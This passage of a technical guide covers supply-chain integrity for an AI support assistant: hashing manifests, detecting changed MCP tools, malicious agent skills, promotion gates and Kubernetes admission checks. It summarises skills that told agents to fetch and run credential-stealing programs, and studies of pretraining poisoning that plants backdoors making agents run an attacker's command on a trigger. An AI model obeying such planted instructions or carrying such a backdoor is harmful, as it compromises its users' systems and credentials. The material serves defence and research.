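system prompt          sha256 3b7e...    sha256 3b7e...
tool: issue refund     sha256 52c8...    sha256 b90e...
permissions            sha256 8e67...    sha256 14d3...
whole manifest         sha256 7af3...    sha256 0c16...
```

The old signature no longer matches, and a reviewer can see from the two changed lines where to look. The reviewer can't tell from the digests what changed or how much it matters, so the company also has to keep the text of every version.

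The approval should refer to the digest of the whole manifest, because a test result applies to a combination of parts. A system prompt that works well with the support model might work badly with the hosted one, even if the prompt is unchanged.

The manifest pins the rules for what the agent may save to memory and for how long, but it can't pin the memory's contents, which grow with every conversation. Each saved note needs a lineage record, as each passage in the index does. A note based on a customer's message is untrusted text that the model will read again later, much like a poisoned document.

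### Canonical form

Most configuration files use JSON, a text format for structured data. These two lines contain the same information:

```
{"tool": "issue refund", "limit": 50}
{"limit":50,"tool":"issue refund"}
```

Two configuration files that differ only in order or spacing still have different digests. An editor or software library can reorder or respace a file when saving it, and if every such change raised an alert, people would soon ignore the alerts.

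The remedy is to convert the data to a canonical form (one agreed way of writing it) before hashing. The RFC 8785 specification defines such a form for JSON. It sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and writes each number in one fixed way. Both lines above then become the second one and have the same digest.

Everyone who computes the digest must prepare the text the same way. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a scanner that stripped whitespace from server descriptions before hashing them. A later check hashed the raw text and wrongly reported 34 of 781 results as out of date.

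Converting a configuration to canonical form can also remove differences that matter. The order of a list can matter, for example if a program applies the first permission rule that fits. Even invisible characters may matter in prompts, descriptions and skill files, and Liu and colleagues searched skills for instructions hidden in comments and invisible characters. The safe choice is to leave these texts unchanged and standardise only the JSON structure around them. The program should also send the model the canonical version, because otherwise reordered fields would change the model's input without changing the digest.

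### A hosted model behind a changing name

The company never receives the hosted model's weights, so it cannot hash them. A general name such as "large-model" often refers to whichever version the provider currently recommends, so the company could test one model on Monday and use another on Tuesday.

Many providers also offer dated versions, which they promise not to replace. A company should use these, but it can't see whether the provider has changed the filters or hidden instructions around the model, or now runs it at lower precision. Providers also retire old versions, which forces the company to test and approve a new one.

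Repeated tests can detect some of these changes. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Model Equality Testing, a method that collects answers from a hosted service and a trusted reference model, then checks statistically whether both sets could come from the same model. The test is statistical because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the company has no copy of the model, it could use answers it saved on the day of approval as a weaker reference.

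Such a test is better at detecting an unannounced update than deliberate deception. Chen and colleagues also cite work showing that a provider can adapt one model to pass as another. For the support assistant, the simplest precaution is to leave refunds to the model the company runs itself and use the hosted model only to draft answers.

### A remote server whose behaviour changes

The company can hash the tool definitions that the courier's server sends and compare the hashes at every connection. But the courier can change the program behind a definition without editing the definition.

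Chen and colleagues measured how often tools change in this way. They recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers, then sent the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses by more than their normal variation, although the servers' version numbers were pinned. None of these changes was evidence of malice. Three were weather tools with legitimate content updates. One recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and within 55 days its responses no longer resembled the recorded ones. The other three changed after a reinstall of the same version brought in a newer release of a library it depends on.

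ProbeID, the system that Chen and colleagues built, turns this kind of measurement into a check:

1. When the company approves a tool, the program generates valid requests from its schema and stores the responses, leaving out details such as timestamps.
2. Before later use, it sends a secret random selection of the same requests.
3. It compares the new responses with the stored ones and refuses the tool if they differ too much.

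The selection has to be secret, since an operator who knew the test requests could answer just those correctly. If a tool always gives the same response to the same request, even a few dozen requests can reveal a fairly rare change:

```
responses changed for 1 request in 20

32 test requests    1 - 0.95^32  =  about 81% chance of detection
64 test requests    1 - 0.95^64  =  about 96%
```

But 16 of the 59 real tools varied from one request to the next, and a check that allows for normal variation will also let small changes through. In one experiment, a version of ProbeID with such a tolerance accepted altered tools 14 out of 22 times when one response in twenty was wrong.

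Chen and colleagues also ran an agent on 16 tasks with tools they had secretly altered. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose altered behaviour the test requests never triggered. The benchmark's success score was perfect with and without the alterations, so a company that monitored only that score would not have detected them.

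A full check can take up to 512 requests per tool. That many parcel lookups are acceptable, but testing a refund tool requires a sandbox where no money moves.

Comparing responses can't detect a tool that does its job correctly and copies the data elsewhere. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* with a validly signed tool. A guard that restricts which addresses a tool may contact missed the leak in every trial, because the data went to a permitted address. Their system gives each call a fresh copy of the tool that holds only the data the call's destination may see, and they detected no leaks in 153 attack runs. The support assistant can't isolate a program on the courier's machines this way, but it can leave out the customer's name and send just the tracking number.

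None of the available substitutes is as strong as a digest of the code:

| Substitute | What the company gets | What can change without notice |
|---|---|---|
| Dated model version | The provider's promise that the name always refers to the same model | Anything the promise doesn't cover, or everything if the provider breaks it |
| Signed tool definition | Proof that the operator approved this description and schema | The program behind them |
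| Contract | A right to advance notice and compensation | Any change the operator hides or overlooks |
| Repeated tests | Evidence that responses to the test requests still match | Responses to other requests, and side effects |

If the operator publishes the server's code, the company can run its own copy and avoid much of the problem. It should pin the whole container image, because pinning only the server's version wouldn't have prevented the three changes after a reinstall. According to Help Net Security, an MCP server set to "latest" fetches any new version each time the agent loads it.

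### How often registered tools change

The official MCP registry lists thousands of public servers but does not store their tool definitions. Kraishan found none in the registry's 72,606 version records from August 2026, so a company can check last month's description of a tool only if it saved a copy.

Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed at least once without changing any identifier. This figure overstates the problem because it includes every rewritten description, and 36.4% of the servers had one. The 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their name but moved to a different host are more worrying. Most of these moves were probably routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a connected program could distinguish them from a takeover.

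Bharti followed the registry for 89 days and found a much lower figure, with only 3.3% of server descriptions changing within 30 days. The two results are compatible because Kraishan looked back over up to eleven months and left out servers with a single version, while Bharti followed all servers present on a given day. Both studied the short summary in the registry, not the tool descriptions that a model reads.

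*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. A company that pins tool definitions should therefore expect regular mismatches, nearly all harmless, and needs someone to review them.

Comparing every server's digest takes very little computation and catches every changed description. Bharti found that rechecking just the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

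Openly malicious tool descriptions seem to be rare. Kraishan scanned 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions, found none, and calculated an upper limit of 0.027%. That limit is too low because his scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories. Using that number instead raises the limit to about 0.09%. The scan would also miss disguised instructions and any descriptions a server sends that aren't in its public code.

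### Malicious skills in public registries

Attackers have targeted skills far more openly. The first large wave hit ClawHub, the registry for an open-source personal assistant now called OpenClaw. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* counts 28 malicious skills from January 27 to 29, 2026, and another 386 from January 31 to February 2. Most posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency and stole passwords and keys. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 over almost the same days. The two counts probably overlap, so adding them would count some skills twice.

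In June 2026, the security firm AIR tested whether a skill could change after its review. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm's harmless fake skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that the skill told agents to fetch further instructions from a link, and that AIR replaced the content there after the skill had passed. The skill file never changed, so its digest would still have matched.

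A real attack followed in July. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an account that copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name. The copies appeared on the registry skills.sh on July 5 and were clean at first. On July 11 the attacker altered them so that agents would run a program that stole credentials. The copies stayed up until August 2 and had more than 1.7 million installs in total. One user can install several skills several times, so this total isn't a count of victims.

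The attacker had put the malicious instructions in a secondary setup document, while the main skill files described ordinary tasks. A manifest that covered only the main file of each skill would have missed the change. The attacker also published two malicious Python packages in July. Defenders spotted both within two hours, but the skills stayed online for three weeks after the change, which suggests that defenders watch skill registries much less closely than package registries.

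Estimates of how common malicious skills are differ by a factor of about 100:

- Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026, or 0.16%. One actor had made more than half of them, and the registries removed all 157.
- *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed cases in a set of about 150,000 from seven registries, or roughly 0.27%. Of these, 262 were in registries that already had security checks.
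- The security firm Bitdefender, as Unit 42 reports, found malicious content in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks.

Bitdefender looked at one young platform around the time of a large campaign, so its figure is weak evidence about other registries. The 0.16% figure is probably somewhat low, because Liu and colleagues counted a skill only if it misbehaved in a sandbox and two reviewers agreed. A skill that waited longer than the 60-second test could have escaped detection. Their initial automatic scan flagged 4,287 skills, about 27 for every one they confirmed, so most alerts were false, as with scans of model files.

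### Proposals for signing and listing the parts

*ETDI* (2025), an early proposal for MCP, identifies one-time approval as the basic weakness. After a user accepts a tool, the connecting program usually doesn't fetch the definition again and compare it, so a changed description or schema takes effect without a new approval. The proposal ties each tool definition to its provider through OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard. Koch cites a later design that signs a manifest of tools, records it in a transparency log and refuses to run anything that fails the check. Both are research proposals, and *MCP-38*, a list of threats from March 2026, still describes MCP as having no integrity check for tool definitions.

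Existing software can compare tool definitions without a new standard. Chen and colleagues note that Vercel's toolkit for AI developers has functions that fingerprint tools and detect changes. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a program that sits between an agent and its tool servers and raises an alert when a tool's schema differs from a stored baseline. A company that uses either should make sure the comparison includes the tool's description, because the model acts on that part most freely.

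Official work started later. The charter of the Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group dates from June 2026. The group's scope includes server identity, but it passes proposals to the groups that own the relevant parts of the standard. Chen and colleagues report that the group still lists tool identity and changes in behaviour as open problems.

For skills, Aun and colleagues mention signed catalogues, which show who published the exact files. For agents that work with other agents, the A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol defines an agent card, a file that lists an agent's abilities and address. The publisher can sign the card, but the signature has the same limit as one on a tool definition, because the agent behind the card can change.

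Bills of materials for agents are at an early stage. Koch describes kBs-aibom, an open tool that lists the parts of a running agent system and marks each fact about them as declared, inferred or unresolved. This helps with remote servers, whose operators may declare a version that nobody else can check. The G7 list has no element for system prompts or permissions, so two companies' bills of materials may not be comparable.

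The documented cases show which kind of evidence would have helped:

| Case | Pinned digests | Signature from the expected publisher | Repeated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake skills on ClawHub, early 2026 | No, they were malicious from the start | Yes, where they imitated a known publisher | Possibly, in a sandbox |
| AIR's skill with a replaced link, June 2026 | No, the file stayed the same | No, the publisher made the change | Only after the replacement |
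| Copied Paperclip skills, July 2026 | Yes, if pinned before July 11 | Yes, if the company expected the real maker | Only after July 11 |
| 370 MCP servers that moved host | Yes, if the manifest pins the address | Only if the signature covers the address | Only if responses changed |
| Documentation tool with new responses | No | No | Yes |

A bill of materials would not have blocked any of these, but a company that had installed a Paperclip copy could have used a bill of materials to find the affected agents on August 2.

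AIR's skill is the hardest case for a manifest because the dangerous text was never in the file. The company can refuse skills that fetch instructions from elsewhere. If it needs such a skill, it can copy the linked text into the skill's folder, where the digest covers it, and block the agent from fetching the original.

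## How a promotion gate checks the evidence

Evidence protects customers only if a release without it can't go live. A promotion gate enforces this by checking each release and its evidence against a rule. Each company writes its own rule, which CoSAI sees as an advantage because the company can tighten it as soon as it hears of a compromise.

### A rule for the support assistant

The gate works from a release manifest, which lists the digest of every part of the release. Suppose the company has inspected and signed both model files itself. Its rule could look like this:

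```
GATE RULE, SUPPORT ASSISTANT, VERSION 9

digests        every part matches its digest in the release manifest
signers        serving image          build platform
               both model files       model review team
               product index          indexing pipeline
               agent configuration    release team
attestations   serving image: provenance from the build platform
               support model: signed review of its chat template
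scan           both model files are GGUF or safetensors
               the image scan finished and left no open alerts
BOM            every library is on the pinned list
               every model and ancestor has an approved licence
tests          a pass, and no failure, for this manifest's digest
               the pass is less than 14 days old

every line holds     promote
anything else        block, and record which lines failed
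```

The index line covers the snapshot that goes out with the release. Nightly updates go through their own checks. Here is what the rule does with four releases:

| Line of the rule | Release 16 | Release 17 | Release 18 | Release 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digests | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Signers | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attestations | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Scan | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
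| BOM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Tests | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Decision | Promote | Block | Block | Block |

In release 17, a developer raised the refund limit from 50 to 500 euros after the tests had finished. The release team signed the new configuration, so its signature is valid, but the test result refers to the manifest with the old limit.

Release 18 contains a corrected model file that the company's synchronisation job copied from the quantiser. The digest check passes because the build program computed the expected digest from that file. The quantiser's signature is also valid, but the rule accepts only the model review team's signature, and nobody has reviewed the new chat template.

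The build for release 19 ignored the pinned list and installed a version of LiteLLM that had appeared an hour earlier. The gate blocks the release whether or not that version is malicious. The release passed its tests, but a library can steal passwords without changing the assistant's answers. If this version is malicious, the tests have already run it on the test machines, so the company should check the BOM line before testing starts.

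A gate may need an option between promoting a new file and rejecting it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that can allow, quarantine or block a file. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model with no known signer, in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing and how to fix it, for instance by converting the file or getting a signature. An organisation with a sandbox can load the model there and block it if the model tries to contact an outside address. This is a position paper with a plan for measurements but no results yet.

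### Four places to check

Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking integrity at every step, and the company can divide its rule between four points:

| Point | What a check there can cover | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | The whole file and its signature, with time for slow scans and human review | The other parts the file will run with |
| Build pipeline | The libraries the build fetched, their BOM, and the finished release manifest | Anything that changes between the build and the servers |
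| Cluster admission | The images, digests and start-up options that a server is about to use | Files that a program downloads after it starts |
| Download at start-up | Every byte of the model as it arrives | Changes after the download |

The build pipeline should write the release manifest last, because teams often edit templates and settings after signing, as Arif and colleagues observe.

A cluster is a group of machines that run containers under common control, usually with Kubernetes. Kubernetes starts containers in pods, each of which holds one or more containers that run together. A pod's specification lists its images, storage and settings. During cluster admission, before Kubernetes accepts a pod, it sends this specification to admission controllers, which are programs that can reject the pod.

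Kyverno and the Sigstore policy controller are admission controllers that can require every image reference to include a digest and every digest to have a valid signature from a permitted signer. If the pod passes, the cluster fetches the image by that digest, so the machine runs the bytes that the controller approved.

### Why some model downloads escape admission

Models often reach a server by another route. KServe is a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes. Its documentation describes a storage initializer, a program that runs inside the pod and downloads the model before the model server starts. The download happens after the admission controllers have admitted the pod.

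Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, compared four ways to deliver a model in KServe:

| How the model arrives | What downloads it | Does the machine keep a copy for later starts? | Can an admission check tie the reference to the bytes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an extra container beside the model server | The cluster's container software | Yes | Yes, if the reference includes a digest |
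| As an image volume | The cluster's container software | Yes | Yes, if the reference includes a digest |
| As a container image that the storage initializer fetches | The storage initializer | No | No |
| As files from an object store or Hugging Face | The storage initializer | No | No |

Like the first two paths, the third packages its model as a container image with a digest. However, the pod's specification includes that image only in an instruction to the storage initializer. An admission controller could read the instruction, look up the model and add a digest, but it couldn't observe what the initializer later downloads.

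An image volume makes the files in a container image available inside a pod without a second container. Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* proposed the feature, which has been stable since version 1.36. Many clusters run older versions and may have to wait years for it. Some products let the customer choose how models are delivered. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Storing models*, for example, lists both object storage and container images. A team that picks object storage because it is familiar loses the admission check, perhaps without realising it.

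The paths also differ in speed. With a 14 GB file, the size of the support assistant's original model, the first start took 443 seconds with an image volume and 138 with object storage. Later starts on the same machine took 11 seconds with the image volume and 128 with object storage, because object storage required downloading the whole file again. For most companies, the image volume, which admission can check, will therefore also be faster over time.

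### An admission rule that reads the AI-BOM

According to Kliukovkin, Kyverno and the policy controller still needed custom configuration in July 2026 to find references to image volumes. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) includes a working Kyverno rule that finds them. The rule requires the model to come from the site's own registry by digest, carry the operator's signature, and have an AI-BOM that is signed with the same key and declares an approved licence.

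Mikhalev tests the rule with seven pods, every day and on every change. In a run on October 18, the cluster admitted the one valid pod and refused the other six, each for failing the condition it was designed to fail. One refused pod used a model signed with the operator's key, which would have passed a gate that checked only signatures, but the model's AI-BOM declared a GPL version 3 licence and the site allows only Apache 2.0 and MIT.

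The licence condition passes if any model in the AI-BOM has an approved licence, which is enough when there is only one model. The support assistant's AI-BOM lists three, so the Apache 2.0 entry for the quantised copy would satisfy the condition even if nobody had approved the base model's custom licence. Before the condition is used for the support assistant, it should be changed to require an approved licence for every model. Koch warns of the same mistake with test results, where one passing result can hide a failing one for the same requirement.

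### Checking the model as it downloads

When the storage initializer fetches the model, the check has to happen inside the pod. The simplest form is digest pinning, in which the pod's specification contains the expected digest and the initializer rejects any model that doesn't match it. For a model with many files, the specification can pin the digest of the signed manifest. Kliukovkin has proposed adding digest pinning and OMS signature checks to KServe's storage initializer.

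To find out what pinning would cost, he timed downloads with and without SHA-256 hashing:

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hashing during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hashing in a separate pass afterwards | 203.6 s (+7.0%) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

Hashing a 140 GB file during the download added under 0.1% to the time because the processor could hash data faster than it arrived. Hashing it in a separate pass added about 20 minutes because the machine had only 32 GB of memory and had to read the whole file from disk again.

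These figures come from a single machine that also hosted the object store. The 140 GB download ran at only about 63 MB per second, probably because one disk had to read and write every byte. A server with faster disks would lose less time to a second pass. On a very fast network, hashing could become the bottleneck even during the download. Kliukovkin didn't measure signature checks, which can add requests to outside services.

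The timings show only that KServe could check digests quickly. In July 2026, the enforcement design was still a proposal under review by the KServe community, and Kliukovkin, who wrote it, expected that it might change. A company should confirm that its version of KServe includes the check before relying on it.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the model validation operator, which looks for pods with a particular label. It adds a small container to each pod to verify the model's OMS signature against an expected identity and issuer. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start.

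This check runs only on pods that carry the label. A pod without it starts normally with an unverified model, so the company also needs an admission rule that rejects unlabelled pods. Sigstore describes the operator as alpha software, although Red Hat includes it in its signing product. Kliukovkin points out that the operator has no option for pinning a digest.

The support assistant does not need either tool. Its serving image can contain a short start-up script and the expected digest of the 3.5 GB model file. The admission controller verifies the image, and the script then hashes the model file and exits if the result does not match the expected digest.

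### When a check can't finish

Sometimes a check produces no result because the signature file is missing, a certificate service doesn't respond, or the verifying program crashes. The gate then either lets the release through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed).

Kliukovkin's design fails closed on every error. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass it by deleting the signature.

Failing closed means that anyone who can damage the stored model can keep new servers from starting, and an ordinary outage at a signing service can have the same effect. Kliukovkin accepts this trade-off. The company can make this less likely by keeping a copy of the last approved model on each machine and storing everything the verifier needs inside the cluster.

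Many tools also have a warn mode, which starts the pod and reports the failed check. It is useful for a few weeks before enforcement begins, to find out which existing models lack signatures. It should have an end date, because an unverified model is already answering customers by the time someone reads the warning. In Kliukovkin's proposal, a company could switch on enforcement one team at a time, and only cluster administrators could weaken the setting.

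### Checks that pass without checking

A verifier can also report success without having compared anything. Hill built a program that verifies bundles of test evidence, and an outside engineer fooled it with a bundle that gave the number of results as 9,999 when the real number was 3. He had replaced the contents of one evidence file with the single word "null" and listed the correct digest for the new contents. The verifier had nothing to compare, so it found no mismatch and reported a pass.

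Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, then disabled his verifier's refusals one at a time to see whether any test would fail. He could remove 75 of the 112 without a failure. Blocking four more forgeries he found by hand barely improved this. Writing a test for each refusal raised the share whose removal made a test fail from a third to 94%, and later to 100%. Hill measured only his own program, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

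Hill also cites a flaw found in 2022 in cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing container images. When a user asked cosign to confirm that an image had a certain type of attestation, it could report success even if the image's only valid attestation was of another type. A gate that used cosign to require a signed test result might have accepted an image with only a provenance statement.

A company should therefore test its gate with releases that ought to fail, as Mikhalev does with his six planted pods. It should also check that the gate gives the right reason for each refusal. If a gate rejects an unsigned model only because of a typo in a rule, it will start accepting unsigned models when someone fixes the typo.

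### Old versions with valid signatures

A signature stays valid even after the company finds a fault in what it signed. Suppose the model review team approved an earlier version of the support model and later discovered that its chat template leaked order numbers. In a replay or rollback attack, someone with access to the model store could restore that version with its genuine signature, and every signature check would pass.

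Digest pinning prevents an attacker from substituting an older signed file, because the older file has a different digest. If the company relies on signatures instead, Kliukovkin recommends that the rule also specify the model's name and version. Otherwise, an attacker could even substitute a different model that the same team had signed. His proposal leaves open how a verifier should learn that a version is out of date.

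Companies also need to go back to old releases on purpose when a new one is faulty. The gate can keep a short list of releases that servers may run, and the security team can remove one as soon as it learns of a problem. The team would permanently remove release 15 of the support assistant, which contained the malicious LiteLLM.

Evidence can also be out of date. Koch would tie each approval to both the artefact and the digest of the gate rule in force at the time. If the company adds a line about LiteLLM to its gate rule, a release that passed under the old rule has to go through the gate again.

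### Changes after the check

The gap between checking a file and using it is longest when the check covers a name that a program resolves later. In the workflow for a model registry on pkg.go.dev, the pod's specification gives only a model's name and version, and the registry supplies the details when the pod starts. If someone changes the registry entry after admission, the pod loads a model that the admission controller did not check. Putting the model's digest in the specification solves this, as long as a program in the pod compares that digest with the downloaded file.

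Even after a file passes a check inside the pod, another container in the pod could alter it if the two share storage. Giving the model server read-only access doesn't stop other containers from writing to that storage. The company should keep unnecessary containers out of the pod and restrict who can run commands inside it.

If the model server crashes while its pod keeps running, Kubernetes restarts the server without repeating the initial download and check, so the server loads whatever is on the shared storage. The model validation operator has an experimental mode that keeps rechecking the files while the pod runs. For a 3.5 GB model, it is simpler to check the files with a start-up script in the model server's own container, because the script runs at every restart.

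None of these measures helps against someone who can edit the pod's specification or the gate rule, because they can change the expected digest. Kliukovkin's design assumes that both are trustworthy. The company has to protect them with access controls and require a second person to approve changes.

### Emergency exceptions

Sometimes waiting for all the evidence is more dangerous than going ahead without it. Suppose a library in the live assistant turns out to be stealing passwords, and the full test suite for a clean replacement takes nine hours. If the gate has no official procedure for such emergencies, someone will probably switch the gate off, and may forget to switch it on again.

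An exception should be narrow and should end by itself. For release 20, it could look like this:

```
EXCEPTION 41

release        20, manifest sha256 d7c4...
gate rule      version 9
suspends       tests: full suite
requires       short test of refunds and order lookups
reason         replaces a compromised library
approved by    head of operations
expires        24 hours after approval
```

The exception names one manifest, so nobody can use it for another release. Koch wants the gate to record such a decision as "waived", not as a pass, so an auditor can later find every release that went out without full evidence. Under his rules, no exception may cover the identity of the people involved, the match between the evidence and the exact artefact, or the integrity of the gate and its records. Release 20 can therefore skip the full test suite for a day, but its digests still have to match.

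Koch also distinguishes a waiver from a deferral, which leaves a problem for later and doesn't allow the release to proceed. Nobody may relax the rule while the gate is applying it to a release. A team that thinks a requirement is wrong can change it for future releases but needs an exception for the current one.

An exception's expiry date has no effect if the gate runs only at promotion, so a separate program has to compare the live releases with the list of exceptions every hour or so. If the full tests haven't passed when exception 41 expires, someone has to decide whether to extend the exception openly or take the assistant offline.

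### How often organisations enforce

No published survey seems to measure how many organisations block AI releases that lack this evidence. Kliukovkin reports that even for signed models such as NVIDIA's, checking the signature when a server downloads the model is still manual work.

Studies of ordinary software suggest that collecting evidence is much more common than acting on it. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) found that only 0.56% of repositories had an SBOM that served a policy, such as managing licences or assessing vulnerabilities. Even those 620 SBOMs included components with serious known flaws that were still unpatched. The study covers public code, and many of the projects are small or abandoned, so the share is probably higher among companies with security teams.

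*Supply Chain Insecurity* (2024) examined popular programs for reading SBOMs and found that they didn't verify signatures. A company using one of them could have applied a strict rule to an SBOM that an attacker had edited. Some of these programs may have added this check since then.

*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) found that AI coding assistants rarely verified research software before installing it. When a signed build attestation was available, they checked it in 4 of 192 trials. They checked an SBOM in 1 of 192 and a signed release in none. In another 192 trials that offered all the kinds of evidence together, they checked none of it. All the checks came from one of the models tested. A company whose developers use such assistants should put the check in the build pipeline, where it runs automatically.

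Registry policies may influence package signing more than individual habits do. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) cites research by Schorlemmer and colleagues, who found a correlation between how widely people sign packages and the policies of the registries that host them.

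## Should evidence be required before release?

A promotion gate takes staff time to run and sometimes delays a release that had nothing wrong with it. The argument for having one anyway goes like this:

1. Test results apply only to the exact artefact tested.
2. If the company doesn't record which artefact it tested, a later swap can go unnoticed.
3. Some harm occurs when a program loads an artefact or first uses it, before monitoring can respond.
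4. An artefact's history is hard to reconstruct afterwards.
5. The checks cost less than the losses they prevent.

Therefore, valid evidence should be a condition of promotion.

The claims about tests, swaps and history support collecting evidence, but a company could do that without blocking releases. The case for blocking depends mostly on the claim about early harm, because a company that could undo any damage the next day could release first and check later. The claim about cost determines how much evidence to demand.

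Only part of the argument has data behind it:

| Claim | What people have measured or documented | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Tests apply only to the tested artefact | Experiments with quantised copies and edited chat templates | Which changes justify new tests |
| Unrecorded swaps go unnoticed | Individual cases | How often it happens |
| Harm can come before a response | Attacks that stole passwords as soon as a program started | How much of it better monitoring could stop |
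| History is hard to reconstruct | Attempts to rebuild a few quantised models | How much history an investigator needs |
| Checks cost less than losses | The time it takes to compute digests | Staff costs, and the number and size of losses |

### Which changes need new tests

In the attack by Egashira and colleagues, a model behaved well at full precision and badly once quantised, which is good evidence that a test result doesn't carry over from one version of a model to another. But most changes are harmless. When Liu and Tsai switched off one compiler setting, they got a different file whose quality they couldn't distinguish from the original's. A company that repeats a nine-hour test suite after every changed byte will waste a lot of time retesting harmless changes such as spelling corrections.

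The gate doesn't have to treat every mismatch the same way. It can hold the release until someone has seen what changed, and the company can decide in advance that new weights need the full test suite and a corrected product name needs only a short one. The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much testing it needs, though, as the sentence deleted from the refund tool's description showed.

### Backdoors in correctly signed models

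A test can also cover exactly the right file and miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If an attacker plants one through the training data, the model's maker will sign the weights in good faith. An honest quantiser will then carry the backdoor into the 3.5 GB file, and every digest, signature and provenance statement will still be correct.

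In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much poisoned text such an attack needs. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then a run of random words. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

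The poisoning attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size tested with 250. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

That makes the poison very hard to find by sampling. Suppose an average training document has 1,000 tokens:

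```
training text, 13-billion-parameter model    260 billion tokens
documents, at 1,000 tokens each              260 million
poisoned documents                           250, or 1 in 1.04 million

documents to read at random for a 95%
chance of finding at least one               about 3.1 million
```

The study has important limits. Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Anthropic writes that it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment with a trigger that switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

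A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor through to a working agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software fix. Each stated as fact that a certain trigger calls for a certain command, which downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. The attacker can change that script at any time. The researchers then trained each model on clean data to follow instructions and use a command line.

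The backdoor survived. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the target's machines. The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. In another version, the attacker had to plant a rare string of characters where the agent would read it, and the largest agent's rate was 10.5%.

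On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the command, and their ordinary test scores matched those of clean models. On another set of trigger-free tasks, they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts. A test team that checked only whether answers were correct would probably count those attempts as ordinary mistakes.

The two studies together do not show that 250 documents can hijack an agent. In the second study, the 0.1% of poison was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. That result comes from a single training run with the rare-string trigger. Nobody has shown how these numbers change for models much larger than 4 billion parameters.

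A release can pass every integrity and provenance check and still contain a backdoor, which is a valid objection to requiring this evidence before release. But provenance records help once someone discovers the backdoor, because the company can look up which of its models are affected.

Better evidence about training data could help earlier. Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of that data as part of an agent's security, but they say screening is hard because a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, and the poisoned documents they used had no conspicuous format to search for. They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. The support assistant's refund program must therefore enforce its own limit, even if the evidence about the model raises no concerns.

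### When the trusted signer is compromised

Nobody can count unnoticed swaps, so the evidence for the second claim consists of cases that someone eventually noticed. The altered Paperclip skills, for example, stayed online for three weeks. Server logs and unusual behaviour sometimes reveal a swap without any digests, but a log may show only that someone uploaded a file, and a backdoored replacement can behave normally for months.

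A harder problem is that the swap may come from the person or pipeline whose signature the company trusts. At TanStack in May 2026 and LiteLLM in October, the projects' own release systems signed the malicious packages. Friedman and Leiserson point to the earlier attack on the compression software XZ Utils. Investigators traced it to a single contributor whose real identity is still unknown. That contributor had become a trusted maintainer, so the release would have passed a check of the publisher's identity.

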